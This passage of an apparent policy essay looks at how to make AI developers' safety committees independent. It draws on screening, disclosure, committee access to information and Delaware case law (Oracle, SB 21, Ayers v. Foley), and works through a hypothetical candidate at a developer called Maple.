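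The main drawback of a strict independence test is a shortage of candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 people are able to judge whether an advanced model is safe to release. Of these, 240 work for a developer or own shares in one, and half of the remaining 160 have worked or studied with a senior executive at the company in question. Of the 80 left, only 20 have the time and want the job. If six developers each need five members from much the same 20 people, they can't fill all 30 seats.

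Fan and Nguyen's proposed law would make this shortage worse because it would require all three members of each committee to be both independent directors and AI safety experts. A committee could instead combine a few AI experts with people who have managed safety in aviation or nuclear power. If each committee had five members and only two had to be AI experts, the six committees would need 12 experts, and 20 candidates would be enough.

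Disclosure excludes nobody, so it avoids the shortage of candidates. Nili proposes that companies disclose more about directors' independence so investors can hold boards to account. But in Rose and colleagues' experiment, directors favored a friend more after the company had disclosed the friendship. Members of a safety committee should therefore disclose their ties to someone who can refuse the appointment or exclude them from a decision, whether or not the ties are also made public.

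Candidates can evade either measure by leaving things out. Shared employers and board seats are easy to check, but most friendships leave no public record. Requiring candidates to sign a declaration, and removing anyone who answered falsely, would at least make omissions risky.

### Guaranteed information and staff

Neither a screen nor an outside appointment gives a committee information about what is happening inside the company. Hill and Nili (2024), in *Independence Reconceived*, argue that a lack of ties to management is a poor test of independence, because boards also need to avoid rubber-stamping decisions that managers make in good faith. This matters for AI because a manager may sincerely believe that a model is safe. A committee member with no ties to that manager will still approve the release if the manager's summary is all they see.

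The supporting evidence comes from the Boeing and Blue Bell cases and from banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board. None of it shows how much a safety committee with its own staff would reduce the risk of an accident.

A committee would need the right to see full test results, question employees without management present and hire outside experts. Fan and Nguyen propose a committee that draws on both in-house and outside experts, requires periodic audits and recommends a compliance framework to the board. SB 53, a state law, already helps a little by requiring large developers to give staff who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers. Developers must share these reports with directors at least once a quarter, but they may release several models in that time, so a report could reach directors after the model it concerns has been released.

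These rights require money and time, and each extra person who sees confidential results could leak them. Management can also easily weaken these rights. It can send a thousand pages the night before a vote, describe a new model as an update that doesn't need approval, or provide the committee with staff whose careers depend on the company. The committee should therefore control its own budget, and its rules should let it postpone a release until it has had time to read the evidence.

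### Case-by-case inquiry: the Oracle decision

The last addition is to ask whether a particular person can judge a particular decision fairly. In Delaware's best-known example, the Oracle case, two Stanford professors had to assess a shareholder lawsuit against fellow directors with ties to Stanford. The suit was over shares that four directors sold in January 2001, shortly before disappointing results cut the price by 21% in a day. The chief executive, Lawrence Ellison, had sold about $894 million worth.

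The professors' lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the resulting report ran to 1,110 pages. It recommended dropping the case.

The judge in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003) was Leo Strine, who later wrote the Blue Bell opinion. He accepted that nobody dominated or controlled the professors. Both had tenure, so they could not lose their jobs for recommending a lawsuit. But he thought a test of domination was too narrow, because it would let a director investigate his own brother as long as both were successful and strong-willed.

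Strine asked instead whether the Stanford ties would weigh on the mind of a reasonable person in the professors' position. He didn't find that they had been lenient, and noted that someone in that position might even be tougher on a friend. The risk of bias in either direction was enough for him to reject the committee's request.

He also made the standard depend on the decision. He reasoned, as he later did in the Blue Bell case, that accusing a fellow director is harder than voting against one and so requires more independence. He described the exchanges' definitions as "blanket labels that do not take into account the decision at issue". A safety committee could make the same distinction, because a member who can fairly judge whether a model needs more testing may be unable to judge whether an old friend hid the test results.

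The burden of proof also mattered, because the professors had to show that they were independent. H2O's casebook note *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* explains that the same ties might not have troubled a court at an earlier stage, when shareholders bear the burden. Dallum (2009) says that courts rarely reject such a committee's request.

This kind of inquiry is slow, and its outcome is hard to predict. Strine took 71 pages to settle one question about two people and conceded that the approach leaves some uncertainty. A safety committee may have only days before a planned release, so it would have to examine most ties when it appoints a member and leave only unusual conflicts for later.

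An inquiry also fails if people leave out the important facts. The professors' report mentioned only a few of the Stanford ties. The rest emerged when the shareholders' lawyers demanded documents. Those ties included $4.1 million in personal donations from one of the accused directors and talks about a $170 million scholarship program in Ellison's name. Whoever conducts the inquiry for a safety committee will need similar access to documents.

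Management could also use a flexible test to exclude its critics. If bias in either direction counts, management could argue that a member who has publicly called the industry reckless can't judge the company's models fairly. This is a reason to have someone outside management decide who counts as independent.

The professors warned that a ruling against them would make it harder to recruit academics. Strine called this "overwrought", since Stanford alone had about 1,700 professors and a company of Oracle's size could find others elsewhere. His answer is less convincing for AI safety, where far fewer people have the necessary knowledge.

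### Delaware's 2025 law

Delaware has since given the exchanges' tests more weight through SB 21, which its legislature passed in March 2025. Under the amended statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, once a listed company's board has determined that a director meets the exchange's criteria, courts presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship.

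Under the law, nomination by someone with an interest in the transaction is also not, by itself, evidence against a director's independence. That fits poorly with the research on co-option, although a court can still weigh the nomination alongside other facts. Friendship can still be a ground for doubting independence, because the law's definition of a material relationship covers any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's judgment.

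A shareholder of the energy company Clearway challenged SB 21 after it paid its majority shareholder $117 million for an interest in a wind project. He argued that the legislature could not stop Delaware's Court of Chancery from granting remedies for deals that had followed the new law's approval procedures, and could not apply those procedures to past deals. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). It mentioned the presumption about exchange tests but did not have to rule on it.

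A lower court first applied the presumption in June 2026, in Ayers v. Foley. The case concerned a $50 million share award to William Foley, the founder and chair of the insurer Fidelity National Financial (Gibson Dunn, *In a Decision of First Impression*, 2026). Several directors had served on the boards of other companies linked to Foley, and some had invested alongside him in professional sports teams. The court held that these ties and allegations of friendship were not enough to overcome the presumption.

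Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption*, explain that the court considered how serious the facts were rather than how many there were. The court also applied the presumption outside the approval procedures, when deciding whether a board could fairly consider a shareholder's demand to sue. Oracle concerned a later stage, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a committee like the Stanford professors' would now benefit from it. Strine's result in Oracle depended on many ties that together created doubt, and a case like that may be harder to win if the presumption applies.

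SB 21 doesn't govern how an AI developer chooses a safety committee, and its presumption covers only listed companies. Developers could still mistakenly treat passing the exchange test as proof of independence because a Delaware court would presume that directors who pass it are independent. The presumption makes lawsuits more predictable and lets courts dismiss weak ones early, but it doesn't make the test any better at identifying people who would stop a dangerous release.

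### A candidate who passes the test

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer called Maple is considering Dana Reyes, who studies how AI models fail, for its safety committee. Maple uses the NYSE's independence test.

| Fact about Reyes | Result under the bright-line test | Addition that could deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Left a job at Maple four years ago | Passes, because the limit is three years | Screening |
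| Earned $90,000 from Maple as a consultant last year | Passes, because the limit is $120,000 | Screening |
| Works at a university institute to which Maple gives $3 million a year | Not covered | Disclosure and case-by-case inquiry |
| Worked with Maple's chief executive at another startup for five years | Not covered | Screening and case-by-case inquiry |
| Got the chief executive's recommendation for the seat | Not covered | Outside appointment |

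The donations would not disqualify Reyes even if they were much larger. Tung explains that a company must disclose large gifts to a tax-exempt organization only if a director is one of the organization's executive officers, and Reyes is not.

An outside appointing body would first look for other candidates, because the chief executive, whom the committee has to check, recommended Reyes. Suppose the body finds nobody with comparable knowledge and offers Reyes a single six-year term. Reyes then owes the seat less to the chief executive and has no renewal to worry about, but the two used to work together.

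Screening would require Reyes to stop consulting, since Reyes can easily do so. The shared job is harder to judge, because studies disagree about how much harm the chief executive's former colleagues do. The appointing body could reasonably accept Reyes as an ordinary member but choose someone else as chair. It should reject Reyes if two of the other four members had similar ties, because the chief executive's former colleagues would then hold a majority.

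Guaranteed information would also help. In the toy example with five votes, even co-opted directors blocked a bad project once they had seen the full analysis. If Maple's testers send their results straight to the committee, Reyes can't rely on the chief executive's summary as a reason to approve a release. Reyes is also better able than most members to notice a missing test.

Under case-by-case inquiry, whether a member should vote depends on what the committee has to decide. Reyes could vote on whether a new model needs stronger safeguards against misuse. But if a tester alleged that the chief executive had concealed a dangerous result, Reyes should step aside, because the vote would mean judging a former colleague whose company pays for the institute's research. Four members would remain, so the committee's rules should specify what happens if they split 2–2. A tie would block a release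 if the rules require a majority in favor.
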